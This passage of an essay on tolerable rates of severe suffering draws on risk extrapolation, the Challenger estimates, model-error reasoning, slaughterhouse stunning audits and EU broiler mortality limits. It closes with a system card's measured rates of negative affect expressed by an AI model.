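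How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. If a doctor visits each flagged settler, finding nine people in agony is well worth 10,000 unnecessary visits. If a flag stops the settlement from growing, one false alarm could cost the founders a fortune. They would do best to use a sensitive test to decide who needs help and a much stricter one to decide whether to halt growth.

### Estimates that stand in for observation

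Regulators of rare disasters can't wait for millions of observations either, so they calculate small risks from larger ones that they can measure.

Toxicologists extrapolate from high doses, as Mantel and Bryan did, and the answer depends on the curve they choose. Suppose a dose gives tumours to 10 per cent of laboratory animals and people receive a thousandth of it. Their risk is 1 in 10,000 if risk is proportional to the dose, but 1 in 10 million if it is proportional to the square of the dose. Testing the low dose on a few hundred animals wouldn't show which is right, because there would probably be no extra tumours in either case. The founders could count the settlers who suffer moderately and extrapolate to the few who suffer severely, but they would have to guess how fast the numbers fall as suffering gets worse.

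Engineers multiply the failure rates of components to estimate how often they fail together. The founders might find that one settler in 1,000 develops an agonising disease and that pain treatment fails one patient in 1,000, and conclude that both happen to one settler in a million. Data on tens of thousands of lives would be enough to estimate each rate fairly well. But multiplying them assumes that the two failures are unrelated. If an epidemic both caused the disease and closed the clinics, and one settler in 10,000 was caught in it, the true rate would be at least a hundred times the estimate. Testing whether the failures are unrelated requires data on about as many lives as measuring the final rate directly.

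The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how wrong such estimates can be. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but by the rule above, that record was compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 8 per flight. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet.

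*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to judge public risks, points out that the engineers who warned against the launch had no large trials to rely on. It argues that the probabilities used in risk management are commonly imprecise and contested, and that experts often have to derive them from qualitative judgements. People still have to use these probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options, as it is for the founders, who could choose to create no one.

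### The chance that the calculation is wrong

An expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, list three ways in which it may not be: the theory may be false, the model may fit the situation badly, or somebody may have made a slip in the calculation. If $X$ is the harm and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

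$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose the founders' model puts the suffering rate at one in a billion. They think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly flawed, in which case they would expect one life in 1,000 to contain severe suffering. The first part of the sum is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. Nearly all of a settler's risk comes from the chance that the model is flawed, and that risk alone reaches the ceiling. Lowering the model's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

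If the settlement would have the American suicide rate should its model prove flawed, the founders could accept at most a 1 in 16,000 chance of that flaw. Few people planning something nobody has built before could honestly claim that much confidence. A second team using a different method would help, because both teams would have to be wrong, though they might share assumptions that neither has noticed.

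In the example, the expected number of victims among ten million settlers is still ten, but there will almost certainly be none, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 10,000. As with the tyrant who might torment a whole settlement, only a separate limit on disasters would cover this danger.

Ord and his co-authors tested their argument on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that physicists had published no such figure and argues that it would not be robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much greater than the estimate itself.

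Taken far enough, this reasoning could forbid almost anything, since any model may be wrong and a critic can always imagine a terrible alternative. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a version of this objection known as Pascal's mugging, after a mugger who wins an argument by alleging a tiny chance of an enormous loss. It replies in part that it matters who raises the concern. The founders' critics have an easier case to make than the mugger does, because in every known human population, far more than one life in a million has involved severe suffering. The critics need only suggest that the settlement will turn out like those populations.

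### Slaughterhouse audits

People already create sentient populations much larger than the settlement's, and set numerical tolerances for some of what happens to them. American slaughterhouses can use *Animal Welfare Audit* (Grandin, 2026), written by a committee of the Meat Institute, a trade body, with the animal scientist Temple Grandin. It covers cattle, pigs, sheep and bison, and its most important measures concern stunning, which is meant to make an animal unconscious before workers bleed it.

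In a plant that slaughters at least 100 animals an hour, the auditor watches 100 of them. If workers use a gun or a captive bolt, which strikes the animal's skull, at least 96 must lose consciousness at the first shot. With electricity or carbon dioxide, the pass mark is 98. A plant below the mark fails the whole audit. But Grandin notes that federal regulations require the first attempt to work, so a plant can pass the audit even if up to four shots in 100 don't meet the legal requirement.

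The rule is stricter once an animal hangs on the bleed rail. A plant fails if a single animal there is conscious, or if anyone commits a wilful act of abuse. Auditors treat an attempt to stand up, natural blinking or eyes that follow a moving finger as proof of consciousness. Regular breathing, or blinking when someone touches the eyelashes, shows only that the animal may soon wake. Workers must then stun it again at once, and if they do so in time, the auditor does not count it as conscious. The audit accepts many false alarms because a second stun takes little effort.

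If an audit finds none of 100 animals conscious on the rail, the plant's true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which is 30,000 times the founders' ceiling. The pass mark for captive bolts is also imprecise, since a plant that fails to stun six in every hundred animals at the first shot would still pass more than one audit in four. The audit's designers say they chose 100 animals partly for convenience, because a separate calculation for each measure might have required 281 animals for one and 70 for another. They also say that animals reach the auditor in groups, so the observations are not independent.

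The Meat Institute recommends that plants also audit themselves every week. A year of weekly audits would cover 5,200 animals. If the audits were representative and found no conscious animal on the rail, they would show a rate below about 1 in 1,700. At that pace, a plant would need almost 580 years to show a rate below one in a million.

The result also depends on what auditors can see. They count the cattle that bellow in the restrainer, as a sign of stress, and fail the plant if more than 5 per cent do. But they count only the animals they can see clearly, and they do not score sheep or pigs stunned with gas. A low count can mean that few animals were distressed or that the auditor could not tell.

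### Deaths in chicken flocks

The European Union has a formula for deaths among broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat. It applies to farmers who want to keep birds at the highest density that the law allows. Under the EU's *Criteria for the Use of Increased Stocking Density*, an annex to a 2007 directive, at least seven consecutive flocks from the same house must have had a cumulative daily mortality rate below

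$$1\% + 0.06\% \times \text{age at slaughter in days}$$

At the end of 2020, the mortality limit for chickens slaughtered at 42 days was 3.52 per cent, or about 700 deaths in a flock of 20,000. A farmer who exceeded it could still keep chickens, but at a lower density.

The farmer works out the cumulative rate by dividing each day's deaths by the number of birds in the house that morning and adding up the results. In a worked example in the Scottish Government's *Welfare of meat chickens and meat breeding chickens*, 549 of 20,200 birds die, which is 2.72 per cent of the flock. The cumulative rate is higher, at 2.85 per cent, because the farmer sends some birds to slaughter early, so each later death counts against a smaller flock. This flock would meet the EU's formula if the farmer slaughtered it at 31 days or later.

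Like HSE's limits, the formula counts only deaths, so it misses constant pain in a bird that survives to slaughter. The preamble to *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) cites a scientific committee's conclusion that fast-growing breeds did not have satisfactory welfare or health. Fast growth can even lower the death figures, since a bird that reaches market weight sooner has fewer days in which to die.

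According to a European Commission report, as summarised on the legislation-tracking website Parltrack, the EU produced about 6.5 billion broilers in 2014. If every flock had been slaughtered at 42 days with mortality exactly at the limit, nearly 230 million birds would have died before slaughter.

### What the percentages reflect

| What people count | Highest rate that passes | Compared with one in a million |
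|---|---|---|
| Animals still conscious after the first shot | 4 per cent | 40,000 times |
| Pigs or sheep not effectively stunned by electricity | 2 per cent | 20,000 times |
| Pigs that show signs of consciousness after gas | 2 per cent | 20,000 times |
| Broilers that die before slaughter at 42 days | 3.52 per cent | 35,200 times |

The last column compares how strict the numerical limits are, not how much anyone suffers. A steer that needs a second shot may suffer for seconds at the end of an otherwise good life, which would not count as severe suffering in the founders' sense. Neither the American audit nor the European formula limits the share of animals whose lives are not worth living.

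These figures may be so high because the people who set them asked what a competent business could achieve. The American pass marks vary with the equipment, although a failed stun with a bolt is no easier on the animal than one with other equipment. Auditors also accept more bellowing from cattle in plants that hold the animals' heads still, because these cattle spend longer in the restrainer. An older version of the scoring passed cattle plants that stunned 95 per cent at the first attempt, and the mark has since risen. HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations was also based partly on what was achievable.

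The other explanation is that animals count for less. A mortality of 3.52 per cent in 42 days, sustained for a year, would kill about 27 per cent of a population, which is about 270 times HSE's limit for workers. The EU also lets farmers whose flocks have low mortality keep more birds in the same space. This makes sense as farm policy, but it is odd in a rule meant to protect the birds' welfare.

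The two explanations overlap, because what an industry can achieve depends on how much it will spend. Some American plants already routinely shoot animals a second time, to protect workers and make sure the animal is unconscious. Farmers could keep fewer birds or slower-growing ones. These measures are feasible but cost money, so a tolerance that doesn't require them shows how people weigh an animal's suffering against the price of meat. Achievability probably explains why the pass mark is 96 and not 94 or 99, but it can't explain why people count several failures in a hundred as a pass.

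Founders who wanted a precedent for a high suffering rate could find one here, but they would have to argue that settlers deserve no more protection than chickens. The comparison is also awkward because, at the EU's limit for 42-day flocks, more chickens would die before slaughter each year than there are settlers. At the American rate, the settlers would raise about 300 million chickens a year, and the limit would allow more than ten million of them to die.

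### Measured distress in AI systems

At least one AI developer has published a rate of apparent distress in its own product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the results of using an automated tool to grade the emotional tone of Mythos 5.1 in samples of real use. The tool found negative affect in 1.5 per cent of about 20,000 conversations on the company's chat service and in about 0.7 per cent of about 20,000 sessions with its coding tool. Of the negative chat conversations, 90 per cent followed a failure at a task and 8 per cent followed abuse by a user.

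A sample of 20,000 is large enough to estimate a rate of 1.5 per cent to within about 0.2 percentage points. But the tool detects expressed emotion. Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences that matter morally, and makes no strong claim that expressed emotion reflects any. Asking the model does not settle the question, because training may have shaped its answers. Mythos 5.1 raised this possibility in 94 per cent of its replies to interview questions about its circumstances.

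The 1.5 per cent is also not a suffering rate in the agreement's sense, since most of it is passing reactions to errors and none of it shows a life dominated by agony. If nobody is there to suffer, the true rate is zero, but if somebody is, the tool may be missing distress that does not appear in the text. Grading another million conversations would narrow the margin of error around 1.5 per cent but leave both possibilities open.
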